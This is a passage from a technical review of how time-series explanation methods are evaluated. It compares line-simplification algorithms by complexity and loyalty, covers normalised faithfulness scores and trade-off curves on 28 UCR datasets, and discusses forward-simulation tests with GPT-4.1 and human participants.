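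On a logarithmic scale, equal settings can still produce different complexity. If α_min is a hundredth of α_max for every algorithm, a logarithmic setting of 0.3 corresponds to a linear setting of about 0.75 for all of them. In the example, the four algorithms then give two, three, four and three segments. Changing the scale in the same way for every algorithm only moves the disagreements to other settings.

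Ranks do not use the size of α. We order each method's distinct outputs from simplest to most detailed and space them evenly from 0 to 1. In the example, Ramer–Douglas–Peucker has three outputs, so one, two and four segments get the ranks 0, 0.5 and 1. Visvalingam–Whyatt has four, with ranks 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Ranks do not depend on units, but a method with few outputs has large steps between ranks. If one method can produce only 1, 2 or 99 segments and another can produce any number from 1 to 99, a rank of 0.5 means 2 segments for the first and 50 for the second.

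We can also rank the points instead of the outputs. This is easy with Visvalingam–Whyatt because it removes points in a fixed order, so a setting of 0.7 can mean keeping the 70% of points that it would remove last. The mapping library geotoolbox uses a quantile as its simplification setting. Optimal Simplification has no such fixed order, as the reappearance of time 2 shows.

The most direct method is to set a target number of segments, such as

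k = 1 + α_c × (n − 2), rounded to a whole number.

For a series of five points, α_c = 0.7 gives k = 3. The table shows how many segments each algorithm produces in the example at a setting of 0.7. For ranks and target counts, the number shown is from the most detailed output that does not exceed the setting.

| Scale | Ramer–Douglas–Peucker | Visvalingam–Whyatt | Bottom-Up | Optimal Simplification |
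|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Logarithmic (α_min = α_max/100) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ranks | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Target of 3 segments | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The agreement in the logarithmic row has little value, since 0.7 on that scale is such a low threshold that no algorithm removes anything.

Many algorithms can be changed to reach a target exactly. Keogh and colleagues list the number of segments as a possible stopping rule for both top-down and bottom-up algorithms. If Ramer–Douglas–Peucker always split at the point with the greatest distance across all current stretches, and stopped after two splits, it would keep times 0, 2, 3 and 4 and produce three segments. Optimal Simplification could store the best result for each number of segments, which would also recover the sizes that a penalty per segment skips. *Computing minimum complexity 1D curve simplifications under the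 Fréchet distance* replaces a threshold with a target count for a different kind of simplification. The Fréchet distance is how far apart two curves get when both are traced from start to finish, staying as close together as possible. After preprocessing in time proportional to the length of the curve, the method can find the closest simplification with at most k kept points in time proportional to k.

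A target count makes complexity easy to compare, but it gives every series the same number of segments. Suppose half the series in a dataset are smooth and need two segments to keep their class, and half are jagged and need 18. A distance threshold might give them 2 and 18 segments, for an average of 10 and a loyalty of 1. A target of 10 for every series has the same average, but the jagged series may lose their class, which would reduce loyalty to 0.5. If the jaggedness were only noise and every series needed 10 segments, the target would do better. A fair comparison should use the same rule for all methods.

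### Counting Bottom-Up's segments

Bottom-Up is at a disadvantage even on a scale of measured complexity. The original version, as Keogh and colleagues describe it, starts by joining the points in pairs, which gives n/2 pieces. In their experiments, they fitted each piece with a least-squares line. Neighbouring lines did not have to meet, so the result could look disjointed, but it followed the data more closely than lines drawn from point to point.

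Because Marti-Perez and colleagues wanted every algorithm to return a selection of the original points, they replaced the fitted line for each piece with a line between its first and last points. Each piece of two or more points then keeps both ends, so s pieces count as 2s − 1 segments, including the lines that join them.

With ten segments, Bottom-Up keeps 20 points of a 100-point series and has a complexity of 0.20. Ramer–Douglas–Peucker keeps 11 points and has a complexity of 0.11, because each of its segments starts where the previous one ended.

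There is a reasonable case for counting the joining lines. Ten separate lines take 20 heights to describe, while ten connected lines take only 11. The jumps between pieces are also part of the network's input, and its prediction may depend on them.

Bottom-Up always makes the merge with the smallest error and was not designed to keep this segment count low. Merging two long pieces removes two segments, adding a single point to a long piece removes one, and pairing two single points removes none. Marti-Perez and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm's purpose is to reduce the number of lines longer than one time step, and they suggest comparing it in future with algorithms that share this purpose.

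The counting rule alone can change the ranking. At 95% loyalty, Bottom-Up ranked last with an average complexity of 0.39, compared with 0.22 for the best algorithm. Counting only the pieces would reduce Bottom-Up's figure to about 0.21 if none of its pieces was a single point, and by less if some were. Bottom-Up might therefore have been level with the best algorithm.

One solution is to make neighbouring pieces share a point, so that s pieces have s segments and the merging cost applies to the drawing people will see. Another is to report both counts. Changing the count for Bottom-Up alone would instead be unfair to the other algorithms, whose drawings have no uncounted jumps.

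### Trees, linear models and attributions

The same approach works for other explanations, using a fraction of depth, weights or words instead of a fraction of points. The two conditions still apply, and some native parameters do not meet them.

Maximum depth is an obvious complexity parameter for a decision tree. If the full tree has depth 10, a normalised value of 0.5 allows a depth of 5. But a tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves, while one of depth 10 can have 1,024, so the same small tree can be at 0.5 on a depth scale and 0.03 on a leaf scale. Comparisons with other methods depend heavily on which scale is used, and the better scale is the one that matches the reader's task. A penalty per leaf behaves like the penalty in Optimal Simplification, and it too can skip some tree sizes.

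For a sparse linear model, we can measure complexity as the fraction of features with non-zero weights. The strength of the Lasso penalty is a less suitable measure. Weakening the penalty usually adds features, but a weight can return to zero when newly added features make it redundant. The number of non-zero weights can then fall even as we weaken the penalty to get a more detailed explanation, which breaks the first condition. Limiting the model to K non-zero weights avoids this.

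Feature attributions give every word or pixel a score, so a complexity setting must determine how many scores people see. *Streamlining models with explanations in the learning loop* describes the usual practice of focusing on the features with the largest weights to keep the information manageable. The paper warns that this suggests the model based its decision essentially on those features, which may not be true.

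We can test for that mismatch by turning the attribution into a simplified input. For example, we can keep the 20% of words with the highest scores, mask the others, and run the network again to check whether the class stays the same. The fraction of words kept is then the complexity, and we can compare attribution methods at the same fraction.

Even on one text, keeping the same fraction of features can preserve different shares of a model's output. Suppose two models each add up four weighted features, all present in the input. The contributions are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Keeping the top half of the features preserves 70% of the first model's output and 90% of the second's.

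### Normalised faithfulness scores

These two models come from Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, who studied a similar problem with scores for faithfulness. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". To compute it, a program removes the features of an input one by one in a given order, records how far the output has dropped from its original value after each removal, and averages the drops:

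AOPC = (1/N) × Σ (f(x) − f(x without the first i features)), for i = 1 to N.

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) removes features in order of their scores and compares the classifier's output on the original input with its output on each simplified input. It averages these differences over every level of complexity, using the size of the output instead of the predicted class. Removing features from the highest-scoring to the lowest gives comprehensiveness, where higher is better. The reverse order gives sufficiency, where lower is better.

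In the first model, removing the features from largest to smallest gives drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, for an average of 0.75. In the second, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, for an average of 0.90. The attributions are exactly right in both cases, but the second model gets a better score because it relies on fewer features.

Interactions between features matter too. Edin and colleagues also considered a model in which either feature of a pair is enough, and another that needs both. They searched through every order of removal to find the lowest and highest possible AOPC, then used these limits to rescale the score:

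normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

The table gives their limits for the four models and adds what a raw score of 0.60 would become in each.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | A raw score of 0.60, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of features, spread evenly | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Sum of features, mostly one | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Either feature of a pair is enough | 0.325 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
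| Both features of a pair are needed | 0.65 | 0.925 | impossible |

A raw score of 0.60 is the best possible for the third model but fairly poor for the first two, and no attribution for the fourth can score that low.

Edin and colleagues then tested twelve language models, built on four architectures and trained on five datasets. On one dataset, the highest possible AOPC averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Normalising the scores significantly changed the ranking of the models by faithfulness. They found eleven earlier studies at leading machine learning venues that had compared raw scores across models, and argue that those studies' conclusions may be misleading.

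Normalising cannot change the order of two attribution methods for one input and one model, because it rescales both scores in the same way, but it can change the order of their averages over several inputs. Raw averages give more weight to inputs whose scores can vary a lot. Suppose the possible scores run from 0 to 0.2 for one input and from 0 to 0.8 for another. A method that scores 0.2 and 0.4 has a raw average of 0.30, and one that scores 0.1 and 0.6 has a higher average of 0.35. After normalising, the first method averages 0.75 and the second 0.625.

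Finding the exact limits is slow because even twelve features have about 479 million possible orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues therefore use a beam search, which keeps only the few most promising partial orders at each step. A beam width of five was enough for four of the datasets, but the fifth, a collection of news articles, needed 1,000. If the search misses the true maximum, the normalised score is too high and can exceed 1.

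The raw score mixed faithfulness with simplicity, but the normalised score no longer rewards a model for using few features. Edin and colleagues think that using few features can be desirable but should be measured separately, with entropy. The entropy of the contributions is 1.28 for the first model and 0.80 for the second, so the second has the simpler explanation, although both explanations are perfectly faithful.

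We could rescale complexity between its limits in the same way. For a time series of length n split into s segments, (s − 1)/(n − 2) runs from 0 for one segment to 1 for n − 1 segments. Marti-Perez and colleagues use a measure that starts at 2/n, which is 0.13 for their shortest series and 0.01 for their longest. Rescaling would remove this difference, but explanations with the same intermediate value could still differ in how hard they are to understand.

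### Equal fractions and a reader's effort

Complexity expressed as a fraction depends on the denominator, which a reader may never see. If a sensor recorded the same heartbeat at twice the rate, a drawing with five kept points would look the same, but its complexity would fall from 5/24 to 5/48. Similarly, a linear model with five non-zero weights out of 20 has a complexity of 0.25. Adding 80 features that the model does not use lowers its complexity to 0.05 without changing the explanation.

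The number of elements usually matters more to the reader than the fraction, since the simplifications with two and 34 segments both had a complexity of 0.20. If people can follow about ten segments, limiting the number rather than the fraction keeps their effort roughly constant across series of different lengths.

Two explanations with the same number of elements can still be unequally complex if their elements differ. Five neighbouring words may form a phrase that a person reads at once, whereas a reader has to guess what connects five isolated words. The problem is greater across forms of explanation, because interpreting a question in a tree, a weight in a model and the slope of a segment takes different kinds of work.

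Even a normalised complexity of 0 does not mean the same thing for every method. The simplest tree is a single leaf, which shows only the most common class, and the simplest linear model is a constant. Both predict one class for every input, so their kappa loyalty is 0. The simplest time series is a straight line whose height and slope can differ for every input, so it still gives some information about each series, and the network may classify many of these lines correctly.

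A study that compares explanations across datasets or kinds of element can report the actual count alongside the fraction, for example "a complexity of 0.10, or nine segments on average". Only an experiment with readers can show whether people find nine segments as easy as nine leaves.

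## Comparing methods along the whole trade-off curve

Comparing methods at one level of detail can favour whichever happens to do well there. Running each method from its simplest output to its most detailed gives a trade-off curve, with complexity on the horizontal axis and loyalty on the vertical. Marti-Perez and colleagues drew such curves for their four simplification algorithms on 28 datasets and based most of their conclusions on summaries of them.

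### Drawing and summarising a curve

For each algorithm and network, they simplified the same 100 series at about 100 values of the detail setting α_c. Each value gives one point on a curve that plots the average complexity of the 100 simplifications against the loyalty of the network's predictions on them. Each curve required about 10,000 simplifications, so testing four algorithms on 28 datasets required about 1.1 million.

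There are several ways to compare two curves:

- loyalty at a fixed complexity, which suits a reader who can only follow so much detail;
- complexity at a fixed loyalty, which suits a user who can only accept so many changes of class;
- the area under each curve, which covers every level of detail at once;
- whether one curve lies above the other throughout.

If the measured points, in order of complexity, are (c₁, k₁), (c₂, k₂) and so on, and straight lines join them, the area is

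Σ (c_{i+1} − c_i) × (k_i + k_{i+1}) / 2.

Marti-Perez and colleagues use kappa loyalty for k and report the area on a scale from 0 to 100. Each stretch of the curve counts in proportion to its width, so a method doesn't score higher just because many of its 100 settings fall in one stretch.

If one curve is never below another, the other three comparisons cannot favour the lower curve. The upper curve has at least as much loyalty at every complexity, so it also has at least as much area under it and needs no more complexity to reach 95% loyalty. We can then call the upper curve's method better without knowing who will read the explanations.

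### When two curves cross

Suppose two methods simplify series of 100 points, with these loyalties:

| Complexity | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The curves cross at a complexity of about 0.17, and the summaries disagree:

| Summary | Method 1 | Method 2 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
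| Loyalty at complexity 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Method 1 |
| Complexity at loyalty 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.16 | Method 1 |
| Complexity at loyalty 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.19 | Method 2 |
| Area (0 to 100) | 90.2 | 91.5 | Method 2 |

Method 1 is better for someone who can follow ten points, and Method 2 is better for someone who needs 95% loyalty. Method 2 scores better on area under the curve because it is ahead over most of the axis, including the whole range from 40 to 100 points, where hardly anyone would call the result a simplification.

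### What the area rewards

The area is also not directly comparable between series of different lengths. The lowest possible complexity is 2/n, which is 0.083 for a series of 24 points and 0.013 for one of 150. If the area starts there, a method with perfect kappa loyalty scores 91.7 on the shorter series and 98.7 on the longer one. Dividing the area by 1 − 2/n would remove this difference.

That correction does not solve the second problem, which is that most of the axis covers drawings more complex than people would read. A drawing with ten segments keeps 11 points. More complex drawings take up 94% of the range of possible complexities for a series of 150 points, and 59% for a series of 24 points.

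For example, suppose one method has a kappa of 0.95 at any number of segments, while a second has 0.5 up to ten segments and 1 beyond. On series of 150 points, the first method has an area of 93.7 and the second has 95.7, although the second is much worse for anyone who wants ten segments or fewer. On series of 24 points, the areas are 87.1 and 72.9, so the ranking reverses even though each method's kappa at a given number of segments is unchanged.

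A partial area, which stops at the most detail a reader would use, avoids this. In the earlier example, the average height of the curves up to a complexity of 0.20 is 0.89 for Method 1 and 0.82 for Method 2. Someone has to choose the stopping point before seeing the curves, and it probably shouldn't be the same for everyone. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Proma and Rosen (2026) asked 30 people to simplify line charts of nine datasets for different screen sizes. The participants' choices of method and level of detail varied with the dataset and the device.

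### The comparison on 28 datasets

The datasets come from the UCR archive, a public collection of 128 sets of labelled time series with 15 to 2,700 measurements per series. To keep the running time manageable, Marti-Perez and colleagues used only the 28 datasets whose series have fewer than 200 measurements. They first compared the accuracy of four kinds of classifier: logistic regression, decision trees, nearest neighbours and convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters along a series. The convolutional networks were the most accurate overall, and all the curves are for these networks. Each dataset had its own network with three convolutional layers.

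The table gives the mean area under the kappa loyalty curve, followed by the average complexity at four levels of plain loyalty.

| | Optimal Simplification | Ramer–Douglas–Peucker | Visvalingam–Whyatt | Bottom-Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean area | 88.3 | 87.3 | 84.7 | 79.9 |
| Complexity at 80% loyalty | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Complexity at 85% loyalty | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Complexity at 90% loyalty | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
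| Complexity at 95% loyalty | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

Optimal Simplification ranks first or ties for first in every row. At 95% loyalty it kept 22% of the points on average, while Ramer–Douglas–Peucker kept 26%. Bottom-Up ranks last in every row, but the rule for counting its joining lines could explain much of that.

Ramer–Douglas–Peucker and Visvalingam–Whyatt, the two algorithms in the middle, are harder to rank. Ramer–Douglas–Peucker's area is 2.6 points larger, and Marti-Perez and colleagues call it the best of the three fast algorithms. But its explanations are as complex as Visvalingam–Whyatt's at 85% and 90% loyalty, and slightly more complex at 95%. The results may differ because the area includes levels of detail that the other rows leave out, or because it uses kappa loyalty and the other rows use plain loyalty. For a user who wants 95% loyalty, these averages give no reason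 to prefer Ramer–Douglas–Peucker.

Optimal Simplification's average lead is also inconsistent across datasets. At 95% loyalty, it needs fewer segments than Ramer–Douglas–Peucker on 14 datasets and more on nine, and the two tie on five. If the methods were equally good and the datasets independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 40% of the time.

Optimal Simplification can lose to other methods on loyalty because it optimizes the balance between squared error and number of segments instead. Røkholt (2026), in *Machine Teaching for Explainable AI in Industry*, notes that simplification algorithms generally have this problem, since the one with the least squared error can still change the class. On BME, a dataset with 128 measurements per series, Optimal Simplification needs eight segments to reach 95% loyalty, while Ramer–Douglas–Peucker needs four.

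The number of segments matters more to a reader than the average fraction. At 90% loyalty, Optimal Simplification and Ramer–Douglas–Peucker both need ten segments or fewer on the same 15 datasets. At 95%, Optimal Simplification does so on 11 datasets and Ramer–Douglas–Peucker on 12. Some of these series are so short that ten segments would hardly simplify them. A SmoothSubspace series has only 15 measurements, joined by 14 segments, so the seven segments needed at 95% loyalty are half the original number.

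Marti-Perez and colleagues regard the low complexities as a strong sign that simplifications are useful for interpretability. The curves show that the networks' predictions usually stay the same when most of the points are removed, but they don't show whether people learn more from the simplified versions.

#### A small inconsistency in the figures

The published complexities seem to count one point too few. By definition, a simplification with s segments of a series with n points has a complexity of (s + 1)/n. On BME, eight segments keep nine of the 128 points, which gives 0.07, but the listed value is 0.06, or 8/128. Dividing the listed segment counts by the series lengths, without the extra point, also reproduces the averages of 0.22 and 0.26 at 95% loyalty. With the extra point, they would be about 0.23 and 0.27. The omission affects every algorithm in the same way, so it does not change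 the ranking, but it matters for claims about very simple drawings.

### Seasonality, stationarity and entropy

Marti-Perez and colleagues also sorted the datasets by three properties.

A stationary series fluctuates around the same level, while a non-stationary one may wander away from it. They ran the augmented Dickey–Fuller test, a standard test for stationarity, on each series. A dataset counts as stationary if at least 80% of its series pass, non-stationary if at most half do, and partially stationary otherwise.

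Seasonality means that a pattern repeats at regular intervals. They measured it by autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and a shifted copy of itself, and called a dataset seasonal if the autocorrelation was above 0.4 for most of its series. They chose the cutoff by looking at the data.

Approximate entropy measures how unpredictable a series' fluctuations are. Datasets averaging 0.23 or less counted as low-entropy, and those averaging above 0.27 as high-entropy.

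All four algorithms had larger mean areas on seasonal datasets than on non-seasonal ones, on non-stationary than on stationary ones, and on low-entropy than on high-entropy ones.

The number of classes made little difference: Optimal Simplification averaged 87.9 with two classes and 88.6 with more.

The four datasets that are seasonal, non-stationary and low in entropy are the easiest to simplify. The table gives each algorithm's area, followed by the number of segments at 95% loyalty.

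| Dataset (length) | Optimal Simplification | Ramer–Douglas–Peucker | Points kept by the simpler of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GunPointAgeSpan (150) | 97.6, 5 segments | 97.6, 5 segments | 4% |
| GunPointOldVersusYoung (150) | 97.7, 6 segments | 98.6, 2 segments | 2% |
| BME (128) | 95.9, 8 segments | 97.3, 4 segments | 4% |
| UMD (150) | 94.9, 8 segments | 96.0, 9 segments | 6% |

Marti-Perez and colleagues report that the highest of these percentages is 5%, but eight segments keep nine of UMD's 150 points, which is 6%. With either figure, the drawings are very simple given that they reach 95% loyalty.

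All three favoured groups contain the same four datasets, so the three patterns are not independent. The last two columns show the published averages recalculated without those four datasets.

| Group (datasets) | Optimal Simplification | Ramer–Douglas–Peucker | Optimal Simplification without the four | Ramer–Douglas–Peucker without the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal (6) | 94.3 | 92.9 | 89.9 | 84.0 |
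| Non-seasonal (22) | 86.4 | 85.5 | 86.4 | 85.5 |
| Non-stationary (22) | 89.3 | 88.5 | 87.7 | 86.5 |
| Partially stationary (2) | 85.1 | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| Stationary (4) | 83.7 | 80.4 | 83.7 | 80.4 |
| Low entropy (10) | 91.7 | 90.8 | 88.5 | 86.4 |
| Medium entropy (9) | 86.7 | 84.8 | 86.7 | 84.8 |
| High entropy (9) | 86.1 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 85.6 |

For Ramer–Douglas–Peucker, the seasonal advantage disappears and the entropy advantage nearly disappears. The stationarity gap holds up better, but it is based on only four stationary datasets.

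Series length may also explain part of the seasonal result. All six seasonal datasets have at least 128 measurements per series, compared with four of the 22 others. The starting point of the axis alone could account for one or two of the 7.9 points between the groups for Optimal Simplification. The same number of segments is also a smaller fraction of a longer series.

The labels for seasonality and stationarity are uncertain. An advantage for seasonal data is surprising, because a repeating wave should need separate line segments for every peak and trough. But a smooth curve that never repeats also correlates strongly with a slightly shifted copy of itself, so the seasonal group may include smooth curves that are easy to simplify. The null hypothesis of the Dickey–Fuller test is that a series is non-stationary, and 15 or 24 measurements seldom provide enough evidence to reject it. Very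 short series may therefore be labelled non-stationary by default.

### Adiac and ECG200

On Adiac, which has 37 classes and 176 measurements per series, Optimal Simplification needs 34 segments for 95% loyalty and Ramer–Douglas–Peucker needs 138. However, the published counts for Ramer–Douglas–Peucker at 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% loyalty are 24, 62, 100 and 138. Each is exactly 38 more than the one before, and adding another 38 gives 176, the full length of the series.

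Measured results rarely line up like this. Most likely, one setting of the algorithm gave about 80% loyalty with 24 segments, the next setting restored the whole series, and the values in between came from a straight line drawn between these two points. Such a jump can happen when most of the detail is small, because a single step of α_c then restores all of it. If this explanation is right, the study never produced a simplification with 138 segments, and the true number at 95% loyalty could be much lower. Trying more settings between the two points would show whether it is right.

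Adiac alone accounts for more than half of the gap between the two algorithms' average complexities at 95% loyalty. Without it, the averages would be 0.22 and 0.24 instead of 0.22 and 0.26. It affects the mean area less. If Ramer–Douglas–Peucker really reached 95% loyalty on Adiac at a complexity of 0.20, its area there would rise by about six points, but its mean area over 28 datasets would rise by only 0.2.

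ECG200 raises a different difficulty. For Ramer–Douglas–Peucker, the segment count falls from six at 80% loyalty to one at 85%, then rises again. By the published counts, Optimal Simplification is simpler at 80% and 95%, while Ramer–Douglas–Peucker is simpler at 85% and 90%.

But the single segment also meets the 80% requirement, which puts Ramer–Douglas–Peucker ahead at three of the four levels. We can avoid the ambiguity by plotting, for each complexity, the highest loyalty reached at that complexity or below. This curve never falls, so each loyalty level has one smallest complexity. But it also keeps every score that was high by chance, so we still need to check the chosen setting on new series.

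### How far the results extend

The 28 datasets provide less evidence than 28 unrelated datasets would. Ten are outlines of finger bones with 80 points each, and these make up almost half of the non-seasonal group. Three of the ten count as low in entropy at 0.23 and two count as medium at 0.24, so a difference of about 0.01 determines which average they enter. Two of the four easiest datasets also belong to the GunPoint family.

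Within a dataset, all 100 points on a curve are computed from the same 100 series. If those series happen to be easy to simplify, the whole curve is too high, and averaging over many settings does not correct the error. Repeating the experiment with new samples would show whether a one-point difference in mean area is stable.

The curves also describe only one trained network per dataset. Another network of the same design, trained from different starting values, could respond differently to straight lines, and a network of a different design could differ more. A later paper, *LLMs as Verbal Translation Layer for TSC Explanations* (Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues, 2026), uses four of the same datasets but explains a different classifier, MiniRocket, which applies a fixed set of small filters and passes the results to a linear classifier. The paper does not measure how loyal simplifications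 are to MiniRocket, so the earlier curves cannot be assumed to apply to it.

The study left out long series, which are the ones people most need simplified. Fractions from short series are a poor guide to long ones, since keeping 22% of 2,700 points would still leave 594. Running time is also an obstacle. The time Optimal Simplification takes grows with the cube of the series length, so a series of 2,700 points would take about 3,600 times as long as one from Adiac. The three faster algorithms would take roughly 23 times as long.

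An average number of segments can hide large differences between classes. Røkholt applied Optimal Robust Simplifications to electric vehicle charging sessions and printed eight of the results as examples. The simplifications of the four normal sessions have one to three segments, and those of the four abnormal sessions have four to 12.

### The November 2025 revision

The researchers revised their paper in November 2025. Røkholt notes that the later version replaces a test that used a language model with one that used people. It also adds the finding that the points simplifications keep typically have high Shapley values.

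The Shapley value of a measurement is the average change it makes to the network's output when the real measurements are put into a neutral series, such as the average of the dataset, one at a time in random order. SHAP, mentioned earlier, is based on the same idea.

The finding is encouraging because the four algorithms do not use the network. If they still keep the points that contribute most to the network's output, the corners of the drawing are useful places for a reader to look.

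Some of this agreement would arise with almost any classifier, though. Suppose a model adds up the values in the earlier series 0, 2, 1, 5, 0, treating every time step alike. With a neutral value of 1 at each step, the Shapley values are −1, 1, 0, 4 and −1. With two segments, all four algorithms keep the first, fourth and fifth points. The average absolute Shapley value is 2 for the kept points and 0.5 for the dropped points. The peak scores highest because it is far from the neutral value, which is also why the algorithms keep it. Comparing kept points with dropped points that are equally far from the neutral series could show whether the algorithms preserve anything specific to a network.

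High Shapley values also do not guarantee loyalty, because they describe the original measurements, while the network's prediction on the simplified series also depends on the straight lines between those measurements.

The revision also summarises its findings in a framework for deciding whether simplifications are likely to help people interpret a given classifier. For an existing classifier, the measured curve seems a better basis for that decision than the dataset's properties, since one curve takes only about 10,000 runs of the network. On GunPointOldVersusYoung, two segments are enough for 95% loyalty, so simplified examples are clearly worth trying. On FacesUCR, which has 131 measurements per series, Optimal Simplification needs 61 segments for 95% loyalty and 35 for 80%, so a developer who finds a similar curve should probably look for another kind of explanation.

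## Whether simpler loyal explanations help people predict the classifier

Measuring the loyalty of the two-segment drawings of GunPointOldVersusYoung involves only the network and the simplification algorithm, not human readers. To find out whether people learn anything from an explanation, researchers use forward simulation. A participant studies the explanation, receives new inputs, and predicts which class the classifier will give each one. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), by Doshi-Velez and Kim, specifies that an answer is correct if it matches the model's output, whatever the true class is.

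### The reader as a surrogate model

After studying the explanation, the participant has some rule h, however vague, for assigning inputs to classes. The participant's score is the share of new inputs for which h(x) = f(x). A surrogate's loyalty has the same formula, with the tree or linear model as h.

An explanation's loyalty can be much higher than a participant's score at predicting the classifier. Suppose heartbeats simplified to three segments keep their class 98% of the time. If the network responds to the height of the second corner but the participant thinks it responds to the slope of the first line, the participant may do no better than guessing. *TSFeatLIME* presents a method that aims to raise the fidelity of surrogates for forecasting models, and it reports a study of 160 people because better fidelity doesn't show whether an explanation helps anyone predict the model.

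The score is a kind of loyalty, so it has the same weaknesses. It can be high because one class is common, and a participant can give the right class for the wrong reason. A participant may also know enough about heartbeats or pedestrians to predict the network without any explanation, so a study needs either a comparison group or tests both before and after the explanation.

The choice of test inputs also matters, because someone who has only memorised the examples should do worse on new ones. *XForecast* (2024), which evaluates written explanations of forecasts, tests predictions on both the original time series and newly generated ones.

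### More detail may help and then hurt

Marti-Perez and colleagues predicted that adding segments would first make a classifier easier to predict, because loyalty improves, and then harder, because the reader can no longer pick out the important features.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose there are two classes, and both the examples and the test inputs are simplified. Let L be the loyalty of the simplifications, and let r be the share of simplified inputs to which the reader gives the same class as the network does. The reader predicts the network's class for the original input if both steps go right or both go wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent,

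accuracy = L × r + (1 − L) × (1 − r).

With invented values for L and r:

| Detail | L | r | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Medium | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Full | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The best level of detail depends on how quickly r falls. If r stayed at 0.90 throughout, the full series would be best. A program can measure L by running the network, but measuring r requires a reader.

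### The test with GPT-4.1

In the May 2025 version of their paper, Marti-Perez and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a language model that also accepts images, as the reader. They gave it four simplified examples of each class and asked it to classify 50 simplified test series, in batches of ten. An answer counted as correct if it matched the network's class for the original series. They repeated this at different levels of detail, using Optimal Simplification. The text mentions eight two-class datasets, but the paper's list of datasets contains eleven.

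GPT-4.1's best accuracy on each dataset averaged 0.82, at an average complexity of 0.39. Marti-Perez and colleagues report that accuracy rose and then fell in almost all the experiments, as they had predicted. GPT-4.1's best accuracy was 0.86 on both datasets they describe in detail, ECG200 and SonyAIBORobotSurface1 (70 measurements per series). The table compares the number of segments at which GPT-4.1 was most accurate with the number that Optimal Simplification needs for loyalty.

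| Dataset | 80% loyalty | 95% loyalty | GPT-4.1's best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 | 3 segments | 12 segments | 53 segments |
| SonyAIBORobotSurface1 | 15 segments | 31 segments | 26 segments |

The Sony result fits the hypothesis well. Accuracy peaks near the bend in the loyalty curve, where extra segments stop adding much loyalty.

On ECG200, the peak comes much later. Loyalty is already 95% at 12 segments, but GPT-4.1 did best with more than four times as many. In the formula, r seems to have kept rising with detail long after L levelled off. This may be because the algorithm simplifies each heartbeat separately. With few segments, the corners of two similar heartbeats can land at different times, which may make heartbeats of the same class look less alike.

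The same gap appears on average across the eleven two-class datasets, where Optimal Simplification reaches 95% loyalty at a complexity of about 0.2, roughly half the level at which GPT-4.1 did best. If people behaved like GPT-4.1, the drawings from a tool that shows the simplest ones above a loyalty threshold would often be too simple.

However, the figure of 0.39 is uncertain. With 50 test series, an accuracy of 0.8 has a standard error of nearly 0.06, and the best score among many levels is likely to be high partly by luck. If GPT-4.1's true accuracy were 0.76 at each of 20 levels, and the errors were independent, its best measured score would average about 0.87. The peak's position would then be random, and its average over several datasets would fall near the middle of the tested range, which is close to 0.39. The repeated rise and fall across datasets is better evidence for the hypothesis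 than the position of the peak.

### Tests with people

In the human evaluation in the November 2025 revision, participants studied labelled typical examples of each class and then classified ten new series. According to the abstract, this evaluation confirms that the complexity and loyalty measures are useful in practice. Røkholt says the result shows that simplified series can make a classifier easier to predict than the original series do, on datasets with different characteristics.

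Martí-Pérez and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on written rules, quote the revision's results for participants who saw unsimplified examples. Accuracy was 66% on Chinatown, 72% on both ECG200 and SonyAIBORobotSurface1, and 96% on UMD. Simplification could therefore raise accuracy on UMD by at most four percentage points, although UMD is one of the four easiest datasets to simplify. A series that needs only a few segments may already have a shape clear enough for people to read without help.

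Detecting a modest improvement takes many participants. A study needs about 440 answers in each condition, or 44 people with ten test series each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 72% to 80%. It needs more if some people are much better at the task than others. Testing the predicted rise and fall takes at least three levels of detail.

#### Counterfactuals and free editing

An earlier experiment used unsimplified curves and varied how much information participants received. Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues (2024), in *XAI for Time Series Classification*, randomly divided 65 students and researchers in informatics into three groups. The first saw three typical series from each class. The second also saw a counterfactual for each one, a similar series that the network puts in the other class. The third could also edit any point of a series and see how the network's class, its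 confidence and the counterfactual changed. Everyone then classified ten new series from each of up to three datasets and could not look back at the examples.

| Dataset | Examples only | With counterfactuals | With counterfactuals and editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ItalyPowerDemand | 65.9% | 61.9% | 60.2% |
| Chinatown | 79.4% | 81.3% | 76.2% |
| Car charging | 65.3% | 54.4% | 55.7% |
| All three | 70.2% | 65.9% | 64.0% |

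The extra information did not help and may have done harm. The six-point gap between the first and third groups is about twice its standard error if the published spreads are standard deviations and the scores are independent. But most participants contributed more than one score, so the evidence of harm is weaker than that.

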